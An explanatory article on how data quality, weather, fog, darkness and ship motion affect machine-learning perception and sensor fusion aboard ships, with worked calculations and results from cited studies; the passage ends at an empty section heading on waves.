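# Data quality and the safety of machine-learning systems at sea

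## How ships use learned models and what data quality means

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. For instance, engineers give it thousands of pictures in which people have marked the ships, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output matches the marks. Ships use such models to detect vessels and obstacles, predict where other traffic will go, choose manoeuvres to avoid collisions and find early signs of wear in machinery. Some models assist a watchkeeper on the bridge. Others steer maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which can operate to some degree without human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for these ships in May 2026.

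All of these models depend on both their training examples and the sensor readings that arrive during a voyage. A fault in either rarely stops the program, which keeps producing answers in the usual form. *Most maritime AI failures will be data failures, not algorithmic* (Korupoju, 2026), an opinion piece by a surveyor at the Indian Register of Shipping, describes a plausible mechanism in which a sensor drifts out of calibration without triggering an alarm, and the model's outputs stay coherent while increasingly diverging from physical reality. The piece gives no count of failures to support the forecast in its title.

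### What the sensors measure

Cameras record light or heat. Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes, and lidar does much the same with laser light. Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, give a ship its position and the time. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares all of these except GNSS, and the first six rows below summarize its comparison.

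| Sensor | What it measures | Resolution | Range | What disturbs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Colour image | 1K to 4K images | Medium | Rain, snow, haze, darkness, glare |
| Thermal camera | Image of emitted heat | 640 × 512 pixels | Medium | Hot backgrounds, heavy rain |
| S-band radar (2–4 GHz) | Distance and bearing of echoes | 10–30 m; 1–2.3° | Long | Echoes from waves, rain, other radars |
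| X-band radar (8–12 GHz) | Distance and bearing of echoes | 1–15 m; 0.5–1° | Long | Echoes from waves, rain, snow, other radars |
| Lidar | Three-dimensional points on surfaces | About 2 cm; 0.01–0.05° | Short to medium | Rain, snow, haze, strong light, reflections from water |
| AIS | Other ships' reported identity and motion | About 10 m, with infrequent updates | Long | Radio interference, transmitters switched off, false signals |
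| GNSS | Own position and time | A few metres in open sky | Worldwide | Jamming, false signals, blocked or reflected signals |

"Long" here means roughly to the horizon, some 20 nautical miles between large ships. *NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives lidar's usual effective distance as 100 to 200 m, which is enough for docking but not for detecting traffic several miles away. The angles in the table matter as much as the distances. One degree spans about 32 m at one nautical mile and 194 m at six, so two boats side by side may give separate radar echoes when they are near the radar but a single echo when they are far from it.

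Most shipboard systems combine several sensors because each sensor misses different information. A camera can show that an object is a fishing boat but does not directly measure its distance or speed. Radar measures both but does not identify the object. AIS identifies the other vessel only if that vessel is transmitting.

### From measurement to manoeuvre

In an invented example, a ship steers north at 10 knots. A fishing boat 3 nautical miles ahead and half a mile to the right of the ship's track is moving west at 2 knots. The ship's camera, radar and AIS receiver all pick it up.

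The readings first go through preprocessing. NavEYE, a shipboard system that Liu and colleagues developed at Wuhan University of Technology, uses fixed rules to decode the AIS, radar, GNSS and compass data, check that key fields are present and values are within their permitted ranges, and filter the data by field of view. For camera images, software steadies the picture, often by finding the horizon, and may brighten it or remove haze. Neural networks, which are learned models built from many layers of adjustable numbers, increasingly do the dehazing, so a learned model can process the image before anything has been detected.

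Modern systems nearly always use a learned model to detect objects in camera images. Most maritime detectors are based on one of two designs, YOLO or DETR, according to the survey by Liu, Song and colleagues. A YOLO network extracts image features at several scales and predicts objects directly from them, while a DETR network refines a set of candidate objects with a transformer, the type of network also used in language models. For the fishing boat, either design outputs a rectangle in the image, a class such as "fishing vessel" and a confidence score. Conventional radar detection instead uses signal processing to pick out echoes that are strong enough relative to the background.

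The ship now holds a rectangle, an echo and a broadcast, all from one boat. Sensor fusion combines them into one estimate. NavEYE does this with statistics. For each possible pairing of an AIS report with a radar object, it takes the differences in latitude, longitude, speed and course, and divides each by its typical error σ:

D = √[(Δlat/σ_lat)² + (Δlon/σ_lon)² + (Δspeed/σ_speed)² + (Δcourse/σ_course)²]

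If the differences come to 1, 1, 2 and 0 typical errors, D is √6, or about 2.4. Without the division, a difference of a few degrees in course would far outweigh the fractions of a degree that separate two positions. The system rejects pairs with D above a set limit, then chooses the one-to-one matching with the smallest total D. It averages the matched positions with weights that depend on distance, because radar error grows with distance while AIS error stays fairly steady. Finally, it matches the result to the camera's rectangles by both bearing and distance, since bearing alone cannot separate two boats when one is behind the other. Neural networks can also match AIS to radar, but Liu and colleagues consider the networks' need for labelled data and computing power an obstacle to real-time use aboard.

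Tracking joins successive positions into a path. Many trackers predict the next position from a simple model of motion and correct it with the next measurement. Some also use a network to compare the boat's appearance from frame to frame. When one source drops out, an abrupt switch from the fused position to radar alone makes the track jump, and software that uses the track may treat the jump as a turn. NavEYE smooths the switch by giving the earlier fused estimate less weight as it ages.

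If both vessels hold course and speed, their closest approach can be predicted from geometry alone. It comes at time t = −(r·v)/|v|², at a distance of |r + vt|, where r and v are the boat's position and velocity relative to the ship. Here r is (0.5, 3) nautical miles and v is (−2, −10) knots, counting east and north as positive, so the closest approach comes in about 18 minutes, at about 0.1 nautical mile (180 m). Learned predictors use recorded AIS tracks to replace the straight line with the paths that ships have usually taken.

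The last step advises the watchkeeper or sends the autopilot a command. Many systems encode the international collision regulations (COLREGs) as rules and search for a course that satisfies them. Others learn a manoeuvring policy by trial and error in simulation. In both designs, a conventional controller usually operates the rudder and engine.

An early error can pass through the whole chain. Suppose the fishing boat's reported speed has stuck at zero. Zero is a permitted value, so the range check accepts it, and the 2-knot difference from the radar's estimate may be too small to break the match. If the predictor uses the reported speed, it gives a passing distance of half a nautical mile (more than 900 m) instead of 180 m, even though all the arithmetic is correct.

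### Data quality and its dimensions

The stuck speed is a failure of data quality. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) represents organisations that set technical standards for ships and inspect them. Its 2024 submission to the IMO, *Data quality and management for the safety of MASS*, defines data quality as the degree to which data meet stated, recommended or obligatory requirements. The quality required depends on the use. A position accurate to 10 m is good enough for a ship in the open ocean but too coarse for the last metres of docking.

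IACS listed several dimensions, or aspects of data that an assessor can judge separately, but did not define them. Indian Register of Shipping's *Guidelines on Data Quality Assessment* (2025) defines most of them. The meanings below follow those guidelines where a definition is available, and the example failures are invented.

| Dimension | Meaning | A failure aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All required data are present | An AIS message lacks the ship's heading |
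| Validity | Values fit their format, type and range | A compass message gives a course of 400° |
| Accuracy | Values match the physical quantity | The radar places a buoy 150 m from its true position |
| Consistency | Content and format agree within and between data sets | One generator logs its temperature every 10 seconds, its twin every minute |
| Timeliness | Data represent the moment required | The collision display shows a position that is 30 seconds old |
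| Integrity | The intended links between items hold | Software attaches one ship's name to another's track |
| Reasonability | Values are plausible in context | A tanker's speed jumps from 12 to 40 knots in a second |
| Uniqueness | No record appears twice | One vessel appears as two targets |
| Relevance | Data suit their purpose | The route planner receives a forecast for another sea area |
| Availability | Users and systems can get the data when needed | A network fault cuts off the radar feed |
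| Portability | Data can move to another system | A new tracker cannot read the old one's files |
| Retrievability | Users can find and read back stored data | Nobody can recover the video of a near miss |
| Continuity | The record has no gaps in time | The camera stream loses two seconds at every file change |
| Compliance | Data follow the applicable standards | A sensor labels its messages with non-standard codes |

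In the IACS scheme, availability, portability and retrievability depend on the computer system that holds the data, while completeness, accuracy and several other qualities belong to the data themselves. Some of these qualities are much easier to check than others. Software can catch an impossible value, such as a course of 400°, with one line of code. Accuracy is harder to check because, as Indian Register of Shipping points out, the true value is typically unknown, so the assessor needs a second source that has already been verified.

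Srinivas (2024), in *IACS addresses ship data quality challenges*, similarly distinguishes among checks on values, checks that information stays uniform as it moves between applications, and checks on how closely data represent the real thing. The stuck speed reading would pass a value check but fail a check against the boat's actual speed.

IACS approved a recommendation on ship data quality in December 2024, but did not turn this vocabulary into common limits. According to the background note in IACS's *History Files (HF) and Technical Background (TB) documents for Recommendations* (2025), no unified set of dimensions exists. Each organisation selects its own dimensions, weights them and sets the thresholds. A supplier's assurance that data "meet quality requirements" therefore means little until the buyer knows which requirements. Under the submission to the IMO, designers would fix the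 acceptance criteria and operators would measure against them at regular intervals. Unless the interval is very short, a fault that lasts four minutes during an encounter can fall between two measurements.

### Training data and live data

Most of these dimensions best fit live data, the readings that reach a model in service. The Indian Register's guidelines deal primarily with time series from onboard sensors. Training data can fail on the same dimensions. For example, labelling a buoy as a boat is inaccurate, and a thousand near-identical frames from one video add little. But a training set can have correct labels, no gaps and no duplicates and still have no images of fog, night or wooden fishing boats. Relevance is the closest dimension to this defect, but a general check for relevance could easily miss it.

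Faults in live data and gaps in training data also need different remedies. Salt on a lens spoils one ship's live data until somebody wipes it off. A condition missing from the training set affects every ship that carries the model, and either the developer has to collect examples and retrain it or the operator has to avoid using it in that condition. Even a sharp, correctly timed image from a clean camera may show a type of vessel that no training image contained. Engineers call such an image an out-of-distribution (OOD) input because it is unlike the training data. The model's measured performance gives no assurance that it will handle such an input correctly.

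### Distribution shift

Probability theory gives the mismatch an exact form. Let x be an input, such as a camera image, and y the right answer, such as the vessels in it. The distribution p_train(x,y) describes how often each combination of input and answer occurs in training, and p_use(x,y) describes how often it occurs in service. Distribution shift means that

p_train(x,y) ≠ p_use(x,y).

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways, p(x,y) = p(x)·p(y|x) = p(y)·p(x|y), and a shift can enter through different factors.

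The inputs to a model may change while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, if a detector trained on grey North Sea images is used in tropical glare, the images will look different, but a tanker should still be labelled as a tanker.

Class frequencies may change, which is called label shift. For example, nine in ten training targets might be merchant ships, but the vessel then moves to a coast where most targets are small fishing boats. Each type of target looks the same as before, but the proportions have changed.

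The relation between a model's inputs and the correct output may also change, which is called concept shift. For example, an engine monitor may have learned that a certain exhaust temperature at a certain load indicates a fouled turbocharger, but after a change of fuel the same reading is normal.

The repair depends on the kind of change. More images of the new conditions can help with tropical glare, and adjusting the assumed frequencies can help on the fishing coast. For the engine monitor, the developer needs new labels because the old ones are now wrong. Real cases mix these changes. In clear-weather training images, a uniformly grey picture almost always means an empty sea, but in dense fog the same picture may have a ship in it. Fog therefore changes both the images and the correct answer for a given image.

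### Measuring a detector

Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. Suppose a set of test images contains 100 vessels, and a detector reports 90 objects, of which 81 are real. Its precision is 81/90, or 90%, and its recall is 81/100, or 81%. The nine false reports may cause needless alarms or turns. The 19 missed vessels are usually more serious, especially if no other sensor detects them.

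A detection counts as correct only if its rectangle overlaps the true one enough. The usual measure divides the area the two rectangles share by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5. Two equal rectangles, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, score exactly 0.5. This test is strict for distant boats because they appear small in the image. A sideways shift of 4 pixels gives a rectangle 100 pixels wide a score of 0.92, but one 10 pixels wide scores 0.43, which is below the threshold, so the detection counts as both a false report and a miss.

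Precision and recall also depend on the cut-off, the minimum confidence score at which the detector reports an object. With a lower cut-off, the detector finds more real vessels but usually reports more false ones too. A measure called mAP50 removes the need to choose a cut-off. Testers average precision over the levels of recall for each class of object, then take the mean over the classes, with 0.5 as the required overlap, which gives a score from 0 to 1. The score is useful for comparing models but less so for judging a ship's safety, because the ship runs its detector at a particular cut-off and a missed boat at 300 m lowers the score no more than one at 3 miles.

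Any of these figures can change without any change in the model. In an invented example, a detector's recall is 95% in clear weather and 40% in fog (real losses vary with the detector and the density of the fog). If f is the share of vessels that appear in fog, average recall is

0.95 × (1 − f) + 0.40 × f.

The detector's average recall is about 93% with 3% fog and 78.5% with 30% fog. Out of 1,000 vessels, it misses about 67 at 3% fog and 215 at 30%, although in both cases it misses six in ten vessels in fog. A test report that gives only the 93% would reassure an owner whose ship sails a foggy route, but the owner needs to know the recall in fog and how many foggy images were used to measure it.

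## What cameras lose in fog, rain and darkness, and how other sensors help

Camera-based detectors miss more vessels in fog mainly because water droplets in the air reduce the contrast between a vessel and its background. Contrast falls quickly with distance, so a boat 100 m away can look almost normal while a tanker a mile away in the same fog is invisible in the image.

### How haze removes contrast

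In their survey of restricted visibility, Liu and colleagues describe a hazy image with Koschmieder's law, which treats each pixel as a mixture of two kinds of light:

g = f·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

Here g is the brightness the camera records, and f is the brightness it would record in clear air, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A is the brightness of the haze. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that crosses the haze intact. It depends on the distance d to the object and on the extinction coefficient β, which is larger in denser haze. The first term is what remains of the object's light, and the second is the skylight that the droplets scatter into the lens.

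A distant ship is usually seen against plain haze of brightness A. Subtracting A from both sides gives g − A = (f − A)t, so the haze multiplies the contrast between ship and background by t.

Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions*, define visibility V as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, about the least that the human eye can make out. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.02 gives β = 3.912/V. If visibility is 1,000 m and a ship is 500 m away,

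t = exp(−3.912 × 500/1,000) ≈ 0.14.

The ship keeps about 14% of its contrast at half the visibility distance. At 200 m it would keep 46%, and at one nautical mile less than 0.1%.

These percentages matter because a digital image stores brightness in a limited number of steps, usually 256. In clear air, a dark hull with f = 0.2 and haze with A = 0.8 differ by 153 steps. In this haze, the difference falls to about 22 steps at 500 m and a tenth of a step at one nautical mile. Software can increase the contrast at 500 m, but not at one nautical mile, where the camera stores the same number for hull and haze.

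Liu and colleagues give simpler formulas for other conditions. Rain adds a layer of streaks, g = f + R. Snow hides part of the scene, g = f(1 − S) + M·S, where S is the share of a pixel that the flakes cover and M is their colour. In low light, g = r·l, where r is the share of light that a surface reflects and l is the illumination. If l drops from 1 to 0.05, a hull that reflects 60% of the light and water that reflects 20% differ by 5 brightness steps instead of 102. Brightening the image by a factor of 20 restores the difference but also multiplies the sensor's random noise by 20. These conditions often occur together, and the survey's combined model applies darkness first, then rain or snow, then haze.

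### Detection scores in simulated haze

To measure how haze affects a detector, a tester needs the same scene at several known visibilities. Nobody can arrange that at sea, and real fog images with a measured visibility are scarce. Feng and colleagues therefore built their scenes in Unity3D, a game engine. They rendered 12,312 images of the same ships, on the same paths and from the same camera positions, changing only the density of the haze.

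They then ran the detector YOLO11, trained on real images from the Singapore Maritime Dataset, on the images at each of 11 visibilities. Its mAP50, a measure of detection accuracy, fell from 0.695 at 4,000 m visibility to 0.587 at 2,000 m, 0.466 at 1,000 m, 0.156 at 500 m and 0.078 at 300 m.

The score falls from 0.424 to 0.156 between 800 m and 500 m, more than it falls between 4,000 m and 1,000 m. Where this steep drop occurs probably depends on how far away the simulated ships are, since more distant ships fade first. A scene with closer ships would keep its score in thicker haze.

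The differences in score between visibility levels are also more informative than the scores themselves. A detector trained on real images may do worse on computer graphics even in clear air, so haze may not explain all of the gap between 0.695 and a perfect score.

### Removing haze from the image

Dehazing software tries to recover f from g. If t and A were known, the formula could simply run backwards:

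f = A + (g − A)/t.

The camera supplies only g, so the software has to estimate the rest. One well-known older method assumes that almost every small patch of a clear photograph contains a pixel that is very dark in at least one colour channel, and it attributes any brightness there to haze. Bright sky and reflective water break this assumption, so the method often fails at sea. AOD-Net, an early neural network, merges t and A into one learned quantity. Most later networks produce a clear image directly from the hazy one. One of them, IPC, matches the hazy image to a learned "codebook" of features from clear images, and a second network scores how reliable each match is.

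Dividing by t also amplifies noise, sevenfold where t is 0.14 and fiftyfold where t is 0.02. Learned methods can limit this by filling in what clear images usually contain. That may help a detector, but it can also add detail that the camera never recorded.

Feng and colleagues applied six dehazing methods to their images and ran the same detector on the results. The table gives mAP50 without dehazing and with two of the six methods, IPC and SGIF-PFF. SGIF-PFF is a network that first makes a rough dehazed image and then uses it to guide the final one.

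| Visibility | No dehazing | IPC | SGIF-PFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 0.078 | 0.314 | 0.074 |
| 400 m | 0.137 | 0.397 | 0.130 |
| 500 m | 0.156 | 0.451 | 0.253 |
| 800 m | 0.424 | 0.588 | 0.434 |
| 1,000 m | 0.466 | 0.622 | 0.486 |
| 2,000 m | 0.587 | 0.681 | 0.652 |
| 3,000 m | 0.669 | 0.693 | 0.708 |
| 4,000 m | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.733 |

IPC had the best score of the six methods at every visibility up to 2,000 m. SGIF-PFF made detection slightly worse at 300 m and 400 m but was the best method from 2,500 m upwards. AOD-Net lowered the score at 3,000 m, from 0.669 to 0.665, and another network, DehazeFormer, made no difference at 1,000 m. The losses are tiny, but they came from methods meant to make ships easier to see. The best method depends on how dense the haze is, so choosing well also requires a measurement of visibility.

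Making an image look better does not reliably improve detection. On FADE, a standard measure of haze density, one dehazed image scored as though visibility had risen from 1,300 m to nearly 3,000 m. But Feng and colleagues compared it with their own image taken at 3,000 m visibility and found distant vessels much less clear in the dehazed one. This is a good reason to judge dehazing by what a detector finds, as they do.

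### Could dehazing justify lifting traffic restrictions?

Feng and colleagues go further and convert detection scores into distances. At 800 m visibility, IPC raised mAP50 from 0.424 to 0.588. Without dehazing, the detector scored 0.587 at 2,000 m and 0.641 at 2,500 m. Interpolating between these two points gives

2,000 + 500 × (0.588 − 0.587)/(0.641 − 0.587) ≈ 2,009 m.

They compare this figure with a table of traffic restrictions that ease at 1,000 m and again at 2,000 m. In their view, the result would give operators of vessel traffic services, the shore centres that manage ships in busy waters, a clear quantitative reason to lift restrictions. The evidence does not support this use, although lifting restrictions is appealing because they delay ships and cost money.

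The main problem with the 2,009 m figure is that the dehazed camera can't show a ship that far away. When visibility is 800 m, a ship 2,000 m away keeps exp(−3.912 × 2.5), or about 0.006%, of its contrast. Beyond about 1,030 m, the dark hull in the earlier example differs from the haze by less than one brightness step in a 256-step image. A noise-free camera with 4,096 steps would extend that distance to about 1,600 m. Averaging many frames could extend it a little more, but the ships and the camera move between frames.

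The score can still rise because it averages over near and far vessels. Suppose 60 vessels are within 800 m of the camera and 40 are farther away. In natural visibility of 2,000 m, a detector finds 42 of the near vessels and 18 of the far ones. In dehazed 800 m fog, it finds 58 near vessels and 2 far ones. It finds 60 of the 100 vessels both times, but its recall for the far ones falls from 45% to 5%. Detecting far vessels gives a ship time to turn or slow down, so an average that hides the failure to detect them is the wrong basis for a speed limit.

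The result is also fragile, because IPC cleared the 2,000 m threshold by only 0.001 of mAP50. A score of 0.586 would have given an estimate of 1,990 m. The other five methods produced estimates between 848 m and 990 m from the same 800 m images, so none of them would have eased the 1,000 m restriction. When Feng and colleagues repeated the work with three other detectors, the ranking of the dehazing methods stayed largely the same but the estimated distances changed, so they conclude that each detector needs its own calibration.

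Even with calibration, a ship in fog could not compute mAP50, because that requires images in which somebody has already marked every vessel. The ship therefore could not simply look up its score in an onboard table, as Feng and colleagues suggest. At best, it could measure the visibility with another instrument and assume that dehazing works as well as it did on average in the simulation.

That assumption is hard to defend at present. The simulated haze is uniform, whereas real fog comes in banks and patches. The only check on real images was a visual comparison of two methods, in which IPC recovered more distant detail than the weaker method. The images had no labels or visibility measurements, and the comparison produced no detection scores. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the gap and plan to collect real hazy images with visibility readings.

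Even if dehazing worked perfectly on one ship, it would not improve the view from other vessels. Restrictions also protect skippers of small boats who have no dehazing software. For now, dehazing is a reasonable aid to detection at distances where the camera still records some contrast, with the restrictions left in place. A case for relaxing them would need measurements of recall at each distance in real fog.

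### Thermal cameras, radar and lidar in the same conditions

Thermal cameras record the heat that objects emit, so darkness hardly affects them. The cameras common on ships work at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres, nearly twenty times that of visible light. Fine haze particles scatter these longer wavelengths much less. The advantage shrinks in dense fog, whose droplets are as large as the wavelength or larger. Heavy rain also weakens the signal.

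Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Restoration-Perception Learning*, collected 2,313 matched pairs of visible and thermal images from the Chinese coast, in normal conditions, fog, low light and strong glare. In fog, the thermal images usually kept more complete outlines than the visible ones. They were also steadier in glare, because sunlight reflecting off the waves affects them less. But a vessel stands out in a thermal image only if its temperature differs from that of its surroundings. Cargo ships and speedboats have hot engines, while fishing boats gave only a weak thermal signature.

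Cai and colleagues also trained a network on both kinds of image to mark the pixels that belong to each type of vessel. They scored it from 0 to 100 on the overlap between the marked and true areas. Their best version scored 59.3 for cargo ships and 81.7 for sand dredgers, but 32.1 for speedboats and 28.9 for fishing boats, so a system that combines two cameras can still outline small boats poorly. These results pool the four kinds of scene and therefore do not measure performance in fog.

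Small objects were also the main difficulty in a 2026 competition on thermal images from German, British and Dutch waters. Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026), in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, report that 63% of the marked objects were smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, and that the typical navigational object, such as a buoy, measured about 8 × 19 pixels. The winning entry reached an mAP50 of 0.83, against 0.63 for the organisers' standard detector. However, it combined six networks and took two to three minutes per image on a data-centre processor, during which a ship at 10 knots travels 600 to 900 m. The standard detector processed about 32 images a second. The third-placed team achieved the largest gain from any single technique by correcting inconsistent labels on wind turbines.

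Radar works best of these sensors in fog. Marine radars use wavelengths of about 3 cm (X-band) or 10 cm (S-band), thousands of times the size of a fog droplet, so the pulses pass through fog with little loss. Raindrops are larger and reflect more. For drops much smaller than the wavelength, the echo's strength is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength, so a given volume of rain reflects roughly a hundred times more strongly at 3 cm than at 10 cm. Large ships therefore often carry both radars, X-band for its finer resolution and S-band for rain.

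Smaller craft increasingly carry millimetre-wave radar, which also measures height. According to Liu and colleagues, it can separate objects whose distances from the radar differ by 0.1 to 2 m. However, its range is short and heavy rain weakens it. *USVTrack* (2025), a collection of radar and camera recordings from rivers, lakes and canals, includes scenes in which the radar detects a boat while water droplets block the camera's view.

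Lidar works well in darkness because it supplies its own light. Fog degrades it more than it degrades a camera, because the light must cross the haze twice. The returning signal falls with t², or exp(−2βd). If visibility is 200 m and the droplets weaken the laser as much as they weaken visible light, a target 100 m away returns only 2% of the signal it would return in clear air. Droplets close to the sensor can also reflect the pulse and produce false points. In any weather, the water surface mostly absorbs the pulse or reflects it away, so a cluster of points in open water often marks a solid object.

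### How fusion weights the sensors

A system that combines these sensors should rely most on whichever works best at the time. Liu and colleagues point out that the sensors do not all degrade at once. For instance, rain may weaken the lidar before it affects the radar, and glare may blind the visible camera while the thermal one still works. The system therefore has to adjust how much weight it gives each sensor during a voyage.

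Statistical fusion commonly combines measurements of the same quantity by weighting each one by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. Suppose a radar puts a boat at 610 m with a typical error of 30 m. A camera estimates the distance from how far the boat's waterline lies below the horizon, also with a typical error of 30 m in clear weather. Fog then blurs the horizon, and the camera's estimate is 900 m. If the system still uses the clear-weather error, it weights both measurements equally and gets a fused distance of 755 m. It calculates an error of only 21 m for that distance, because combining two measurements with 30 m errors would normally improve precision. If the system instead assigned the camera an error of 300 m, the fused distance would be 613 m.

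The same mistake can erase a vessel altogether. Suppose the radar shows an echo with odds of 9 to 1 that it is a real vessel, and the camera detects nothing in that direction. In the earlier invented example, a detector found 95% of vessels in clear weather and 40% in fog. Suppose it also correctly reports nothing for 99% of empty patches of sea. With the clear-weather recall, the missing detection is strong evidence against a vessel:

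9 × 0.05/0.99 ≈ 0.45, or a 31% chance that the vessel is real.

With the recall for fog, it is only weak evidence:

9 × 0.60/0.99 ≈ 5.5, or an 85% chance.

In the first case, a system that discards anything below 50% would drop a real vessel even though the radar worked perfectly, so adding the camera has made the system less safe than radar alone.

Neural networks usually learn their weights. A simple version for a visible and a thermal camera is

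F = w·F_visible + (1 − w)·F_thermal,

where each F is a set of numbers that describes the image and the network computes w from the inputs. Cai and colleagues use learned gates of this general kind to hold back noisy features. For road vehicles, *SAMFusion* (2025) combines two kinds of camera with lidar and radar, and weights their features according to distance and weather. *RAF* (2026), which also fuses cameras, lidar and radar in bad weather, notes that earlier methods of this kind overlook cases where the weather blocks only part of the camera's view. One weight for the whole image is then too crude, because part of the picture is still good.

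A network can learn when to give a sensor less weight only if that sensor sometimes fails during training. In clear daytime recordings, the colour image is nearly always the most informative input, so a network can do well by always relying on it.

### A test of fusion in darkness

Muhovič and Perš (2025) tested this directly in *MULTIAQUA*. They recorded colour, thermal, lidar and other data on a river, a lake and the Adriatic coast in Slovenia. They trained networks only on daytime recordings and tested them on 200 frames from a river at night. Each network had to label every pixel as water, sky, a static obstacle such as the shore, or a movable obstacle such as a boat or swimmer. The score is again the overlap between predicted and true areas, from 0 to 100.

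The table compares a network that uses only the colour camera with two versions of a fusion network called CMNeXt. The last column shows results for the night test on movable obstacles, repeated with the colour image removed.

| Network | Day, all classes | Night, all classes | Night, movable obstacles | Same, without colour image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera alone | 94.3 | 38.2 | 11.9 | – |
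| Ordinary fusion of colour, thermal and lidar | 88.8 | 50.5 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Fusion with modified training | 93.6 | 74.3 | 37.3 | 38.1 |

Ordinary fusion improved the overall night score, but for movable obstacles such as boats it did no better than the colour camera alone. The thermal camera and the lidar worked normally in the dark, but the network could not use them to find boats. When Muhovič and Perš removed the colour image, the network's score for movable obstacles fell to zero, so it had been relying entirely on the colour camera to detect them, even though that camera barely worked in the dark.

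Their remedy needs no night-time training images. The network processes each daytime frame twice, once with all the sensors and once with the colour image set to zero, and training reduces the errors from both passes. The network therefore has to learn to use thermal and lidar data without colour. During training, the version in the table also has separate outputs for the colour data and for the other sensors, so that each group of features becomes useful on its own. Its night score for movable obstacles was more than three times that of ordinary fusion, and its daytime score also improved.

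The modified network still scored slightly worse with the dark image (37.3) than without it (38.1). Several of the other networks Muhovič and Perš tested also did better at night without the colour image. They propose adding a module that estimates the quality of each sensor's data, so that the network can ignore an input that has become useless.

The absolute scores call for some caution because the test frames come from one river on one night. Muhovič and Perš also chose the saved version of each network that did best on the subset they were testing, which makes the night scores somewhat optimistic. Neither point explains the gap between 10.9 and 37.3, because both apply to all the networks. But an overlap of 37 for boats and swimmers is weak for a system that has to avoid them.

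Independent teams had the same problem in the 2026 competition, which used this dataset. The three entries that Kiefer and colleagues report scored between 88 and 93 across all classes by day, which gave almost no indication of which would still work after dark. At night, two of them fell to 37.6, and their scores for movable obstacles dropped from 70.3 to 7.4 and from 60.7 to 13.5. The winner, whose training explicitly modelled poor visibility, scored 70.9 overall and 35.4 for movable obstacles at night.

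There is less evidence for fog. Muhovič and Perš recorded no rain or snow, but they also tested their changes on simulated road scenes, some of them foggy. On the foggy scenes, the fusion network's score rose from 47.2 to 56.7 with both changes, and to 57.8 with the separate outputs alone. But across the whole simulated dataset, using both changes lowered the score slightly, from 47.1 to 46.0. Improving performance in bad conditions may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat in others, so a buyer would need to see both figures.

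*Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions* (2026) likewise reports that fusing camera and sonar data was most robust when sensor quality varied during training. Its proposed next steps include having each sensor's branch of the network estimate its own uncertainty and checking the fusion weights against those estimates. Training on blanked images prepares a network for a camera that delivers nothing, but fog and rain more often leave a partial image, in which nearby boats are clear and distant ones have vanished. The network needs examples of such images too.

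## Heavy seas, obstructed lenses and drifting instruments

In heavy seas, even a clean camera in clear air can produce poor data because the ship keeps moving it. Waves also hide small boats and fill the radar picture with false echoes, and spray dirties the lens. Slower faults, such as a loose bracket or a clock that runs slow, occur in calm weather too and are harder to notice because the readings still look normal.

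### How ship motion changes the image

Suppose a ship pitches 5° up and 5° down every 8 seconds. Its camera turns at up to about 3.9° per second (5° × 2π / 8 s). If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60°, one degree spans about 29 pixels near the centre, so the scene moves at up to 114 pixels per second. A 1/50-second exposure smears each point over about 2 pixels, which does little harm. At dusk, a 1/10-second exposure smears each point over about 11 pixels, so a distant boat 10 pixels high blurs to about twice its height.

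The same motion moves the horizon 145 pixels above and below its usual place. At ten frames a second, the 10-pixel boat can move 11 pixels between frames, far enough that its new rectangle no longer overlaps the old one. A tracker that links rectangles by overlap then loses the boat.

Pitching also disturbs estimates of distance. A single camera can estimate the distance to a boat from the depression angle θ, the angle below the horizontal at which it sees the boat's waterline. If the camera is at height h above a flat sea, the range is

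R ≈ h/tan θ.

The table shows what happens to a camera 15 m above the water when the measured angle is slightly wrong.

| True distance | Depression angle | Range if angle is off by 0.1° | Range if angle is off by 0.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 m | 3.43° | 243–258 m | 218–293 m |
| 500 m | 1.72° | 472–531 m | 387–705 m |
| 1,000 m | 0.86° | 896–1,132 m | 632–2,392 m |
| 2,000 m | 0.43° | 1,622–2,607 m | 924 m to no answer |

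In the last row, an angle that is 0.5° too small puts the boat above the horizontal, where the formula gives no distance. For small errors, the range error is about R²Δθ/h, with Δθ in radians, so it quadruples when the distance doubles. In this camera, 0.1° spans only 3 pixels.

Software can correct for this motion by finding the horizon. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering with Partial Orientation Measurement Integration* (2025), which applies the method to autonomous vessels, computes roll from the slope of the horizon line and pitch from its height in the image. It also allows for the Earth's curvature, which puts the visible horizon about 0.12° below the horizontal when seen from 15 m up. Ignoring that difference would make a boat 1,000 m away seem roughly 150 m farther off. The horizon can't be used to measure yaw, the ship's turning from side to side, because open sea looks much the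 same in every direction.

A learned model does not necessarily correct for camera pitch. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019) tested MonoDepth, a network that estimates distances from single road images. The experimenters cropped each image at different heights to imitate 2° to 3° of pitch either way. The network's output reflected the change but did not fully compensate for it, so the estimated distances to obstacles shifted. The problem could be worse at sea, since a ship in waves pitches more than a car.

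Another approach estimates distance from the apparent height of an object whose real height is known, which is much less sensitive to pitch. *Monocular Vision-Based Coastal Distance Estimation for GNSS-Denied AUV Operations* reports estimates within 100 m of satellite-based reference distances for coastal objects about 500 m to 1,200 m away, and within 200 m for objects up to 1,900 m away. This works for a charted building but not for an unknown boat, whose height would be a guess.

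### Waves that hide boats and waves that look like boats

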